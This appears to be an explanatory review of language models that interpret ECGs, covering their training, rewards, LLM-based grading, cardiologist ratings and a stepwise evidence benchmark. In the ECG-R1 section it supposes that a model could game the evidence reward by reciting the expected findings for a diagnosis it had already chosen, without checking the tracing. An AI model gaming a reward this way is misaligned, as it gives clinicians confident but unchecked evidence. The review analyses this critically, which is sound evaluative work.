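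*OpenTSLM* uses only the signal and compares two ways of connecting it to a language model. Both cut the signal into short stretches and encode each one as a list of numbers. Soft prompts place these encoded stretches among the words in the input, like extra tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence as usual. This is simple, but twelve leads take up a lot of the input, and the memory needed for training grows with the length of the recording.

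With cross-attention, the signal stays outside the text. The developers compress it to a fixed size and add layers to the language model that look up information from it:

$$\text{new } x = x + \gamma \cdot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $x$ is the model's current representation of the text. $Q$ comes from the text, $K$ and $V$ come from the signal, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the formula compares. The softmax produces weights that add up to one and determine how much each piece of the signal contributes at each word. The model learns $\gamma$, which controls how strongly the signal affects the text, and if $\gamma$ were zero, the ECG would have no effect on the answer.

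Cross-attention worked better than soft prompts on ECGs. The developers tested both designs on ECG-QA-CoT, a version of ECG-QA that leaves out the comparison questions and adds a written rationale to each answer. Among the models whose encoder they trained from scratch, the best cross-attention model reached an F1 score of 40.25% and an accuracy of 46.25%, while the best soft-prompt model reached 33.67% and 36.25%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, answered 33.3% of the questions correctly from plots of the same ECGs.

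An encoder already trained on other kinds of time series raised the best F1 score slightly, to 41.92%, but accuracy was then 44.01%. Training helped these small models, yet even the best got more than half of the questions wrong. Part of the improvement comes from learning the expected answer format. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, went from 1% to 38% accuracy after training on plots, and its initial score was probably so low because it failed to answer in the required format.

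### How ECG-R1 learns to write a reading

ECG-R1 is a more elaborate attempt to make a model's written reasoning follow the evidence. Jin and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. An unrelated model with the same name appeared in *JMIR Medical Informatics* that year.

First, a fixed program finds each heartbeat and records 14 features in each of the twelve leads, including the PR interval, the QRS duration and the height of the T wave. This step doesn't use a language model, so an engineer could check the numbers.

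The researchers then took a reading procedure from a 2015 textbook, *ECG from Basics to Essentials*, and arranged it in five phases: rate and rhythm, conduction and axis, chamber size, ischaemia, and the QT interval and signs of abnormal salt levels. The procedure includes numerical limits, such as an upper limit of 440 ms for a normal QTc. The Göttingen physicians used 450 ms, so a model that had learned the textbook's limit would be marked wrong in Göttingen for calling a QTc of 445 ms prolonged.

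Next, a text-only language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, received the measurements, the procedure and the existing report for each ECG. It wrote 30,000 rationales, each with one step for each of the five phases and a sixth step for the conclusion. ECG-R1 was trained to imitate these rationales when given the ECG itself. It was also trained on the question-and-answer data from PULSE.

While training ECG-R1, the researchers randomly withheld either the image or the signal in half of the examples. When they kept both, they occasionally swapped the order. They did this to stop the model from depending on both inputs, and it worked. A version trained without this step scored 81.99 for diagnosis accuracy with both inputs but only 36.77 with the signal alone. With this step, the scores were 80.29 and 77.91.

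Jin and colleagues also prove that the model's expected loss in the worst input condition cannot exceed its average training loss divided by the probability of the rarest condition. This guarantee is much weaker evidence than the experiment. At their settings the rarest condition, both inputs in swapped order, occurs 5% of the time, so the bound is twenty times the average loss.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several readings of the same ECG, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring readings more likely. The reward is:

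$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\text{expected phrases found in step } k}{\text{expected phrases for step } k}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reading contains any reasoning. $R_{\text{diagnosis}}$ is the number of diagnoses that the model and the reference share, divided by the number of different diagnoses across both lists. If the reference lists sinus rhythm and first-degree AV block, and the model lists both plus a thickened ventricle, it scores 2/3. The final term is the evidence reward, and the researchers set its weight, $\lambda$, to 1. DeepSeek chose up to three expected phrases for each step from the rationales it had written earlier.

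The evidence reward compares the model's text with expected phrases, never with the tracing. If an expected phrase is "prolonged PR interval", a model gets full credit for writing it without having measured anything, but no credit for writing "the PR interval is prolonged at 240 ms", because the words are in a different order. Many expected phrases are also predictable from the diagnosis, as missing P waves are from atrial fibrillation. A model could therefore earn the reward by deciding on a diagnosis first and then reciting the evidence that usually goes with it. The researchers took their 3,948 examples for this stage from the 500 most common reports, which probably makes reciting easier.

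Adding the evidence reward to reinforcement learning raised diagnosis accuracy slightly, from 79.96 to 80.29. It had a larger effect on how much relevant evidence the readings cited, and it kept the readings from getting shorter as training went on.

### The comparison on 2,381 cases

Jin and colleagues compared the models on 2,381 ECGs from a test set built for GEM. DeepSeek graded the answers, and a second language model, GLM-5, later regraded them.

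| Model | Diagnosis accuracy, graded by DeepSeek | Diagnosis accuracy, graded by GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 80.29 | 83.29 |
| GEM | 74.70 | 78.99 |
| PULSE | 66.13 | 70.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.48 | 31.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.03 | 20.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.40 | 14.47 |

The gap between the specialised and general-purpose models is too large to be a quirk of grading. The comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B is the most useful, because ECG-R1 is built on it. The two commercial models date from late 2025, and one of them, GPT-5.1 Instant, is designed for quick answers, so their results don't show how today's leading models would do.

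The grader breaks each reading into separate diagnoses and gives each one 0, 1 or 2 points. "Diagnosis accuracy" here is the share of diagnoses that score above 0, so it includes those that earned only partial credit. It isn't the share of patients whom the model diagnosed correctly, and it can't be compared with the balanced accuracy from Göttingen.

Most of ECG-R1's lead over GEM seems to come from better training text. When the researchers trained the ECG-R1 design on GEM's explanations of the same ECGs, it scored 74.32, almost the same as GEM. Training on the new rationales raised the score to 79.33, and reinforcement learning added less than one point. A language model also wrote GEM's explanations, but it had no textbook procedure to follow. In one example from Jin and colleagues, it confused low voltage in the limb leads with the voltage rule for a thickened left ventricle.

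### Rationales from a writer that knew the answer

Hiring cardiologists to write tens of thousands of explanations would be very expensive, so developers have language models write them. The developers' instructions to these models show what kind of text the specialised models learn to imitate.

DeepSeek wrote ECG-R1's rationales without access to the tracings. Its instructions were to assume that the image was available, never mention that it was missing, and use the existing report "as an answer key" while writing as though it were reading the ECG for the first time. The measurements it received are a sound basis for a statement such as "the PR interval is 214 ms", but a weaker basis for describing the shape of a wave. The instructions still called for specific findings in specific leads.

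GPT-4o saw plots of the ECGs when it wrote the rationales for *OpenTSLM*. The developers gave it two possible answers and told it which one to conclude with. They also told it not to mention either answer until the end and never to express uncertainty. But GPT-4o was right only a third of the time when it had to answer such questions from the plots itself. The developers reviewed a sample of the rationales by hand and acknowledge that curated ones would probably be better.

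This method can still teach a model to give the right diagnosis, because the answer at the end of each rationale comes from the dataset. The text before the answer is less reliable, because GPT-4o wrote it to support a diagnosis it already had, and nobody checked most of it against the tracing. The models may also learn to sound certain about borderline cases, since GPT-4o was not allowed to express uncertainty in its examples.

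*OpenTSLM* points out another weakness. Its training method rewards the model for predicting each token of the reference text. The final answer is only a few tokens of a long paragraph, so a model can do well on this measure by writing a plausible paragraph, even if its answer is wrong.

### When a language model does the grading

DeepSeek generated ECG-R1's training rationales, selected the phrases that earned rewards, and graded the results. Unlike its competitors, ECG-R1 had learned to write like DeepSeek, so any bias in the grading towards DeepSeek's own style would have favoured ECG-R1.

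The second grading, by GLM-5, partly answers this concern. ECG-R1 still came first for diagnosis accuracy, although its margin over GEM shrank from 5.6 points to 4.3. Two of its other advantages depended on the grader. DeepSeek found an average of 6.51 correctly described features per ECG for ECG-R1 and 4.25 for GEM, but GLM-5 found almost the same number for both, at 4.18 and 4.05. On the use of evidence from particular leads, DeepSeek scored ECG-R1 well ahead, at 5.81 against 4.41, while GLM-5 scored GEM slightly ahead, at 4.87 against 4.66. ECG-R1 stayed clearly ahead under both graders on the broader scores for reasoning, and four cardiologists also rated its readings above GEM's.

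Models used as graders can disagree sharply about the same reading. Jin and colleagues describe one that correctly reported a slow heart rate and an old heart attack but also suggested two serious problems that were not in the reference report. GPT-4o marked nothing as wrong. DeepSeek split the reading into six claims and gave two of them zero, for a score of 67%. The researchers reasonably prefer DeepSeek because it is stricter, but the score then depends on how finely the grader divides the text.

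DeepSeek and GLM-5 graded each model's reading by comparing it with a reference report, without seeing the ECG. They therefore could not check whether a model had invented a detail that the report did not mention. The reports may not be fully reliable either. The grading instructions describe them as a clinician's interpretation, but the instructions for writing the rationales include a rule for reports that warn about "computer interpretation". At least some of the reports therefore probably came from an ECG machine's software, and a model that matches one of those agrees with software rather than a clinician.

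ECG-R1 loses its clear lead on tests with fixed labels, which don't need a grader. For the five broad classes in PTB-XL, its F1 score was 73.7%, compared with 74.8% for PULSE and 75.8% for GEM. On CPSC2018, a Chinese collection with nine labels, it scored 51.2% and GEM scored 61.1%. It did better than GEM on two other collections, with accuracies of 90.4% against 86.2% and 84.5% against 80.5%. GPT-4o scored only 28.3% on PTB-XL and 10.6% on CPSC2018. Training on ECGs therefore clearly helps under either kind of scoring, but the benefit of ECG-R1's particular method is clear mainly when a language model judges the writing.

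### Specialised models on ward ECGs

ECG-R1 was trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and GEM's training explanations covered the same recordings. The benchmark of 2,381 cases comes from the same project as those explanations. *OpenTSLM* trained and tested its models on different patients from PTB-XL. Splitting the patients is good practice, but the training and test recordings still share a source and labelling style. A hospital that buys such a model will have its own machines, patients and page layout, so the model may perform differently there.

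The Göttingen study is closer to that situation. In January 2026, Soubh and colleagues gave the same 70 ECGs to PULSE and to another specialised model, ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2. PULSE had a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, the highest of any model given the standard prompt, and ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2 had 56.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for PULSE runs from 59.6% to 69.3%, so its difference from ChatGPT-5 could easily be chance. PULSE's plain accuracy was 69.7%, well below the 79% from always choosing the most common answer.

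PULSE missed fewer abnormalities than ChatGPT-5 but raised more false alarms. It found 56% of the abnormalities, while ChatGPT-5 found about a third. Only 31% of the abnormalities PULSE reported were actually present, compared with about half of those ChatGPT-5 reported.

The improvement was large on some questions, although the overall figure doesn't show it. PULSE's balanced accuracy for rhythm reached 86.3%, while no general-purpose model exceeded 55.8%. Its published scores imply that, with a shorter prompt asking only for a brief cardiology-style impression, PULSE found six of nine cases of atrial fibrillation, with three false alarms, and eight of ten cases of early ventricular beats, with one false alarm. None of the six general-purpose models found more than one case of either.

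PULSE had no such advantage on findings that depend on measurement. With the standard prompt, the best general-purpose model did better than either specialised model on first-degree AV block, conduction block in the ventricles, a prolonged QTc, ST shifts and the axis. ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2 flagged 13 of the 14 patients with ST shifts, but it also flagged 46 of the 56 without them. Soubh and colleagues suggest that training on large numbers of images teaches a model to recognise irregular rhythms and oddly shaped beats, but that measuring intervals needs finer detail than the image encoder keeps. Their explanation fits the results, though the study did not test it directly.

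The shorter prompt raised PULSE's overall balanced accuracy to 69.2%, a change too small to be statistically reliable in 70 ECGs. That prompt omitted the paper speed of 50 mm per second, yet the score did not fall, which suggests that PULSE had not been using the speed to scale its measurements.

The study's design may have lowered the specialised models' scores. The researchers cut off these models' answers at 512 tokens and treated any abnormality left out of a free-form report as absent. They did not test GEM or ECG-R1, so it remains unknown whether the newer training methods would have done better on these patients.

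### Newer models and label-only classifiers

CardioThink, which Wu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, reads the ECG signal and writes short sections on rhythm, conduction and wave shape before giving its diagnoses. Its reward depends on whether each section is filled in and whether the final diagnoses match the reference labels but, unlike ECG-R1's reward, does not depend on the content of the sections.

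Wu and colleagues compared CardioThink with PULSE, GEM and several other models, including MERL, a label-only classifier. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Test | CardioThink | MERL | PULSE | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, 5 broad diagnoses | 74.2 | 69.9 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| PTB-XL, 23 narrower diagnoses | 67.0 | 43.0 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| PTB-XL, 19 wave shapes | 50.2 | 32.9 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
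| PTB-XL, 12 rhythms | 90.4 | 51.8 | 74.1 | 83.3 |
| CPSC2018, 9 labels | 67.0 | 63.9 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| CSN, 38 labels | 64.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 | 27.6 |

CardioThink came first on every test, and the classifier beat both PULSE and GEM on four of the six. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because CardioThink had trained on these three collections. The only rivals the researchers mention fine-tuning are the classifiers, so PULSE and GEM may not have been trained on the exact lists of labels. GEM also scored 38.8% on the five broad diagnoses, about half the 75.8% that Jin and colleagues report for the same model on the same classes. Differences in prompting, or in how the researchers turned free text into labels, could produce a gap that large.

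The classifier's published scores also seem inconsistent. For the PTB-XL rhythms, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and sensitivity are both 47.15%, but the F1 score is 51.78%. If all three are averaged over the labels in the same way, F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and sensitivity. The CSN scores have the same problem.

CardioThink provides a rare test of whether writing out the reasoning improves the diagnosis. On the 23 narrower diagnoses, a version that answered directly had an F1 score of 63.24%, while a version trained to write structured reasoning first scored 64.11%. Reinforcement learning then raised the second score to 67.03%, but the researchers did not apply it to the version without reasoning, which might have improved just as much. The 0.87-point gain before reinforcement learning is too small to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that explicit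 reasoning is essential for better accuracy.

The other new model, *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026), was trained on much more data, with 679,112 ECG studies from 186,409 patients, and uses a different kind of reference answer. Many of these patients had also had an ultrasound or MRI scan of the heart. The researchers turned the results into more than five million questions and answers, so the model could learn what the scans had found as well as what ECG reports contain.

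They then tested it on 5,442 ECGs paired with ultrasound results. It detected 86% of patients with at least moderate narrowing of the aortic valve, and 55% of its alarms were correct, although only about 5% of the patients had the condition. It detected 78% of patients with a weakly pumping left ventricle, and 42% of those alarms were correct. It was close to useless for detecting leaks of the pulmonary valve. The ultrasound results are a stronger reference than a report written by another program. But clinicians normally diagnose these conditions from a scan, and they could not confirm most of the answers by looking at the tracing.

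Label-only classifiers can also detect conditions of this kind, and it is not clear that language models detect them any better. Published comparisons on ordinary ECG labels are mixed. Jin and colleagues report that MERL had a higher AUC than PULSE, GEM or ECG-R1 on CPSC2018 (82.8%) but a lower AUC than all three on PTB-XL (74.2%). Soubh and colleagues did not run a signal-based classifier on the Göttingen ECGs, so there is no direct comparison on those ward patients.

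## What do cardiologists say about the models' written reasoning?

Cardiologists gave the written reasoning of specialised models fairly favourable ratings when two groups of developers asked them to judge its quality. Benchmark scores measure that quality only indirectly. Neither group included explanations written by physicians, so nobody knows how high a good human explanation would have scored. The most favourable figure, 92.9% "correct or partially correct", belongs to a model that gets fewer than half of its test questions right.

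### Eighty-four rationales from OpenTSLM

*OpenTSLM* reports a review in which five cardiologists from Stanford Hospital read 84 rationales by the best cross-attention model. Several of the developers also work at Stanford. The developers drew two examples at random from each of the 42 templates for the test questions, and at least two cardiologists read each rationale.

The developers based their rubric on a statement by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association about the competence a physician needs to read ECGs, and on the RIME framework, which medical teachers use to describe a trainee's progress from reporter to interpreter, manager and educator. A reporter gathers the facts accurately, and an interpreter explains what they mean. The rubric's first two questions roughly match those two stages.

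| Question | Possible answers | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model identify the ECG features needed to answer the question? | Yes; some but not all; none | 65.5% |
| Did it connect those features to its final answer appropriately? | Yes; some incorrect logic; completely incorrect logic | 62.5% |
| Did it take the patient's background into account? | Yes; some of it; none of it | 85.1% |

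"Positive" appears to mean a plain "yes". The percentages seem to count ratings rather than rationales, because 62.5% of 84 rationales would be 52.5. All three figures fit a total of 168 ratings, two per rationale, with 110 positive for recognition, 105 for reasoning and 143 for context. With only 84 rationales, the first two figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the cardiologists were about equally satisfied with recognition and reasoning. Context scored higher, but it was mostly the patient's age and notes on recording quality, which the model received as text.

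Some cardiologists were consistently more lenient than others on all three questions. They disagreed most often about the reasoning, usually by one step on the three-step scale. *OpenTSLM* shows these patterns in charts but gives no agreement statistic such as kappa. Probably only two of the five cardiologists read each rationale, so its score depended partly on which two.

### How 92.9% fits with 46.25%

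*OpenTSLM* reports that the model's interpretations were correct or partially correct in 92.9% of cases, across recognition, reasoning and context. The same model correctly answered only 46.25% of the questions in the full test set. These figures are compatible because the first rates the model's interpretations, including partially correct ones, rather than its answers.

Much of the difference probably comes from partial credit, which the test set doesn't give because each answer is either right or wrong. If a question depends on three features and the rationale identifies one, the cardiologist can choose "some but not all", and the case counts towards the 92.9%. A rationale with "some incorrect logic" can count as well.

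The rubric also has no question about whether the final answer is correct. A cardiologist could reasonably approve of a rationale that describes the right features and argues sensibly from them, even if the model then picks the wrong option.

The review also used a different mix of questions from the full test set. Six of the 42 templates account for 57% of the test set's 41,093 questions, but they supplied only 12 of the 84 rationales in the review, or 14%. One rare template has 18 questions in the test set, yet it counted as much in the review as the most common one. If the model does better on the rarer templates, its accuracy on the 84 questions would have been above 46.25%.

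*OpenTSLM* does not give the model's accuracy on those 84 questions, so we can't tell how much the choice of sample mattered. If accuracy was the same as on the full test set, about 39 answers were right and 45 were wrong. Since 62.5% of the ratings approved of the reasoning without reservation, at least 16% of the ratings would then have approved of reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

It is also unclear whether the 92.9% summarizes all three questions. The developers write in their discussion that context was missing only 7.1% of the time. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 92.9% may cover only the question about context. The separate results for recognition and reasoning are therefore more informative. On each of those questions, more than a third of the ratings found something missing or wrong.

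A right answer can also come with a bad rationale. *OpenTSLM* prints several examples from a smaller version of the model, which the cardiologists did not review. In one, the question is whether the duration of the P wave is normal or too long. The rationale gives the usual limit of 120 ms, names the leads to check, and concludes that the duration is normal, but it never gives a duration for this patient's P wave. The model then answers "none", which contradicts the rationale's conclusion. The developers mark this as correct because "none" is the answer in the dataset.

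The review had no comparison group. The model's 62.5% would look impressive if the same cardiologists had read colleagues' explanations without knowing who wrote them and approved of the reasoning in 70% of cases, but poor if they had approved of it in 95%. Including rationales from another model, or from the same model with errors added on purpose, would also have shown how well the rubric separates good reasoning from bad. A human comparison is feasible, since Oh and colleagues had two physicians work through 147 of their benchmark cases and ran three models on the same ones.

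### How cardiologists rated ECG-R1 and its rivals

In the ECG-R1 review, Jin and colleagues compared models by having four licensed cardiologists independently rate the models' readings of 100 cases drawn at random from the test set. Two work in cardiology departments and two in ECG departments, all at Chinese hospitals that none of the researchers lists as an affiliation. The cardiologists used seven scales, each from 1 to 5. On the accuracy scale, 5 means completely accurate, 4 mostly accurate, 3 some errors, 2 obvious errors and 1 severe errors.

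| Scale | GPT-5.1 Instant | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the analysis to the diagnosis | 2.80 | 3.59 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 2.83 | 3.97 | 3.89 | 4.34 |
| Completeness | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.05 | 4.43 |
| Quality of reasoning | 2.80 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.48 |
| Findings the clinician had not noticed | 2.46 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.25 |
| Value for clinical decisions | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
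| Overall satisfaction | 2.66 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

ECG-R1 scored highest on every scale. Its average accuracy rating was between "mostly accurate" and "completely accurate", while GPT-5.1's was slightly below "some errors". This gap of one and a half points on a five-point scale is large, and ECG-R1 also did far better than GPT-5.1 in the automatic grading.

Cardiologists rated PULSE slightly higher than GEM for accuracy, although GEM got more diagnoses right in the automatic grading. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because PULSE's short answers contain fewer statements that could be wrong, but PULSE lost points for completeness and reasoning. A model can look more accurate by writing less, so readers need to consider the accuracy and completeness scores together.

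The seven scales probably measure fewer than seven separate things. For each of the four models, the scores for clinical value and overall satisfaction differ by no more than 0.01. The cardiologists may have formed a general impression of each reading and let it guide several of their scores, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect.

The scale for unnoticed findings gives 5 points for "important new diagnoses or findings", but a finding that is new to the clinician may be one the model invented. The cardiologist has to check the tracing to tell whether it is real. ECG-R1's standard deviation on this scale was 1.78, close to the largest possible for an average of 3.25, so the scores must have clustered near the two ends.

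Some of the other standard deviations are too small to describe individual whole-number marks. PULSE averaged 3.97 for accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.10, but whole-number marks with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.17, the value if 97% were fours and 3% were threes. The published figure may describe the spread of averages, such as one per cardiologist, but Jin and colleagues do not explain it. Without the individual marks or an agreement statistic, it is hard to judge how reliable ECG-R1's 0.45-point lead over GEM is. The paper's description of the method also mentions only the readings from GEM and ECG-R1, so it is unclear whether the cardiologists rated GPT-5.1 and PULSE under the same conditions.

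Jin and colleagues do not report hiding the models' names from the cardiologists. Even without the names, a cardiologist who had seen a few responses from each model could tell them apart, because ECG-R1 writes six steps under fixed headings and GEM writes ordinary paragraphs. The cardiologist might also prefer the more orderly layout for its own sake.

### Other expert reviews from 2026

Two other reviews do report how well the raters agreed. Wu and colleagues had three medical experts rate CardioThink's reasoning on a tenth of the test sample. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.62 and 0.64, so the experts applied fairly similar standards, but another panel could have given somewhat different scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the rationales more clinically valid. However, the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the rationales may have seemed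 better partly because the final diagnoses had improved.

*ECG-RSI* (2026) describes a method that edits ECG waveforms, for example by lengthening the PR interval, and pairs the edited waveforms with answers and explanations. Two physicians independently scored 240 examples, 40 for each of six measurements. They first judged the shape of the waves without seeing the intended change or the model's text. They rated the answers at 0.88 out of 1 and the support for the explanations at 0.76, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. Agreement between the two physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.78.

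The physicians in the *ECG-RSI* review rated the explanations lower than the answers. In the OpenTSLM review, the ratings of the rationales were higher than the model's accuracy on the test set. The two reviews used different tasks and kinds of text, so the contrast is only suggestive. The *ECG-RSI* physicians scored the answer and the explanation separately on the same examples, so readers can identify right answers with weak explanations, which the OpenTSLM rubric does not allow.

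### Can fluent writing raise the ratings?

None of these reviews tested whether cardiologists rate a rationale higher because it is well written. Researchers could test this directly by giving cardiologists polished and plain versions of the same reading, or by adding a false finding to a polished rationale and counting how many cardiologists notice it.

The ECG-R1 review contains some evidence that fluent writing has only a limited effect on cardiologists' ratings. Jin and colleagues describe GPT-5.1's readings as seemingly complete and correct in their terminology. In automatic grading by DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.03 correctly described features per ECG and PULSE only 1.90. But GPT-5.1's readings also contained many wrong diagnoses, and the cardiologists gave them the lowest marks on all seven scales, including completeness.

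Mostly correct readings are harder to judge because a single false statement can appear among several true ones. In one example published by Jin and colleagues, the reference report lists four findings: sinus rhythm, an early ventricular beat after every normal one, a probably enlarged left atrium and a prolonged QT interval. ECG-R1 correctly reported the first two and left out the third. It then wrote that the QTc was about 440 ms, "ruling out significant QT prolongation". Because that sentence uses the right term, a plausible number and the correct textbook limit, a cardiologist would have to measure the interval or read the reference report to discover the conflict. In discussing this case, Jin and colleagues criticise GEM's errors but do not mention the QT interval, although they acknowledge elsewhere that their model still has difficulty measuring it.

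*CARE-ECG* (2026), which introduces another system for explaining ECGs, warns that non-experts may struggle to detect plausible but wrong descriptions of the waves. Experts can detect them more easily, but only if they compare the text with the tracing. A reader who sees only the text can detect a contradiction, a misused criterion or a missing step, but cannot tell whether "the PR interval is 160 ms" is true of the patient.

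Experienced clinicians may not be able to rely on style as a warning sign either. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) tested reports of rare diseases, not ECGs. Each of 32 clinicians saw five pairs of reports, one generated and one published, and tried to pick out the generated one. Most were right on three pairs or fewer, which the researchers counted as failing to distinguish the reports consistently. That threshold is lenient toward the system, because a clinician who was right 60% of the time would still get three or fewer pairs right about two times in three. The result suggests that the generated reports sounded professional, but it does not show that the clinicians would have missed factual errors.

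Comparing a report with the patient's measurements can reveal errors that a reader might miss. Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) did this in *RAG-TRACE* for AI-written reports on 1,083 ECGs from PTB-XL. They gave the models a library of 47 cards with diagnostic criteria, and software retrieved the cards that seemed relevant to each case. When the software chose cards by keyword, 46.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports contained a criterion that the patient's measurements contradicted or could not test.

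In a comparison with matched instructions, retrieval raised the share of reports with an unsupported criterion from 17.4% to 31.1%. The reports detected 62.6% of thickened heart chambers with or without retrieval. The extra criteria could therefore make a report look better justified without improving its detection of this disease. A cardiologist who knew the criteria would recognise them as genuine but would need the measurements to see that they did not apply.

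## Can the models point to the evidence for a diagnosis?

The models tested so far mostly cannot point to the evidence for a diagnosis. They usually identify which findings a diagnosis requires, but they are often wrong about whether a finding is present, and even less accurate about its location or size. These results come mainly from ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark, in which Oh and colleagues question a model about one piece of evidence at a time and compare each answer with measurements of the tracing.

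The automatic graders of ECG-R1 were not given the ECG, so they could not have detected this weakness. On one of the scales that Jin and colleagues used, a reading earns full marks if it cites ECG findings comprehensively and links them to diagnoses, whether or not the tracing shows those findings.

### Where the reference answers come from

The benchmark has more than 6,400 cases from PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. Each case pairs an ECG with a question about one of 17 diagnoses, which include AV block, bundle branch block, thickened ventricles, early beats, heart attacks and ischaemia. Oh and colleagues aimed to take 100 ECGs with each diagnosis and 100 without it from each collection. Rare conditions had fewer positive cases. PTB-XL, for example, had only three of second-degree AV block.

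A program produces the reference answers by marking the waves with a neural network and applying rules to the measurements. Extra rules correct the network's mistakes. For example, the network tends to miss P waves that no QRS complex follows, so the program searches for them again. The program keeps a wave only if at least four of the twelve leads show it at the same time. A logic diagram for each diagnosis specifies which combinations of findings establish it.

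Three internal medicine specialists checked the diagrams and 143 representative cases. Oh and colleagues also reviewed the reasoning path of every case by hand, and kept only ECGs on which the program agreed with the dataset's label. That agreement is weaker confirmation for MIMIC-IV-ECG because, according to Gao and colleagues, its diagnostic statements come from the ECG machine.

Oh and colleagues also tested the wave-marking step on ECGs that experts had annotated. It found all the QRS complexes and about 98% of the P waves. However, they followed an industry standard that accepts a boundary within 150 ms of the expert's mark, a tolerance longer than a normal QRS complex. The test therefore shows that the program finds the waves, but not that it measures them precisely.

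### Left bundle branch block, one question at a time

In left bundle branch block, the electrical impulse reaches the left ventricle late. This delay widens the QRS complex and changes its shape, according to Queen's University's *Analysis and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*. The benchmark's logic diagram divides this pattern into four findings: a prolonged QRS duration, dominant S waves in V1 and V2, an upright QRS without a Q wave in the leads facing the heart's left side, and notched R waves in those leads.

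The test opens with a plain question about whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block. Whatever the model answers, it then goes through four steps for each finding. For the QRS duration, they are:

1. Criterion. The model chooses which criterion it should evaluate. The wrong options include related findings, and abnormalities that this ECG does show but that have no bearing on the diagnosis.
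2. Presence. The model says whether the QRS duration is prolonged on this ECG.
3. Location. The model picks the segment of the ten-second strip that shows the finding, then the range that contains the measured duration: 120 to 130 ms, 130 to 140, 140 to 150, 150 to 160, or above 160. For notched R waves, it picks the leads that show the notch instead of a measured range.
4. Decision. The model says whether the findings so far establish the diagnosis. It can answer yes, no, or that further findings are required. After the first finding the right answer is the last of these, because other conditions also widen the QRS.

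A patient who has all four findings takes the model through 19 questions after the opening one.

### What the scores measure

Initial diagnosis accuracy is the share of opening questions that the model answers correctly. A little over half of the cases are negative, so always answering "no" would score 55.4% on PTB-XL and 50.7% on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

Completion is the share of cases in which the model gets every later question right. Under the strict rule, any error ends the attempt. The lenient rule lets a model continue if it gives a diagnosis too early, when the right answer was that more findings were needed.

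Depth measures how far a model gets through the four steps for a typical finding, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model earns one point each for choosing the correct criterion, correctly judging whether the finding is present, and making the correct decision. The location step is also worth one point, divided equally among its questions. After a wrong answer, the model scores nothing more for that finding, receives the correct answers and moves on to the next finding. For example, a model that chooses the correct criterion, recognises that the QRS is prolonged, and picks the right segment but the wrong range has a depth of 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 for that finding.

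The last score tests almost only deduction, because the model receives all the correct answers up to the final decision and only has to determine whether they establish the diagnosis.

### Seven per cent of chains at best

Oh and colleagues tested the specialised models PULSE, GEM, OpenTSLM and ECG-R1, several open models, and five commercial ones: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-5.2 version they tested dates from December 2025, so the results don't cover today's leading models.

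The best model completed about 7% of the chains under the strict rule and about 11% under the lenient one, compared with 0.2% for random answering. Most models had an average depth between 1 and 2, so they typically chose the right criterion and then gave a wrong answer about presence or location. The smallest models, including OpenTSLM, completed about 1% or less and often gave repetitive or irrelevant answers.

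Two physicians took the same test on 147 of the cases to check that the questions were answerable. Physician A is a general practitioner and Physician B a specialist in internal medicine. Neither saw the program's measurements. The table shows the results for the 73 cases from PTB-XL.

| Reader | Initial diagnosis correct | Chains completed (strict) | Chains completed (lenient) | Depth (0 to 4) |
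|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.15 |
| ECG-R1 | 84.9% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 1.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 1.86 |
| Physician A | 86.3% | 56.2% | 58.9% | 3.47 |
| Physician B | 86.3% | 71.2% | 76.7% | 3.73 |

ECG-R1 got 62 initial diagnoses right and each physician got 63, but ECG-R1 completed only 6 chains, while the physicians completed 41 and 52. A clinician who judged ECG-R1 by its diagnoses alone would miss this difference. On the 74 cases from MIMIC-IV-ECG, the physicians completed 51% and 76% of the chains, and the three models completed between 4% and 7%.

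Two physicians are a small sample, and neither is a cardiologist. The subset also includes one case for each distinct reasoning path, so rare presentations count as much as common ones. None of these limitations could plausibly explain a gap this large.

### How small errors add up

Even the better physician failed more than a quarter of the chains, mainly because each chain is long. If a reader has the same chance $p$ of answering each question correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ questions right is:

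$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

Oh and colleagues write that a case takes roughly eight turns. Over eight questions, a reader who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would get all of them right in 0.95⁸ = 66% of cases, and one who is correct 70% of the time would do so in 0.70⁸ = 6%. In the benchmark's own statistics, the average is higher, at about 11 questions per case, which would lower those rates to 57% and 2%.

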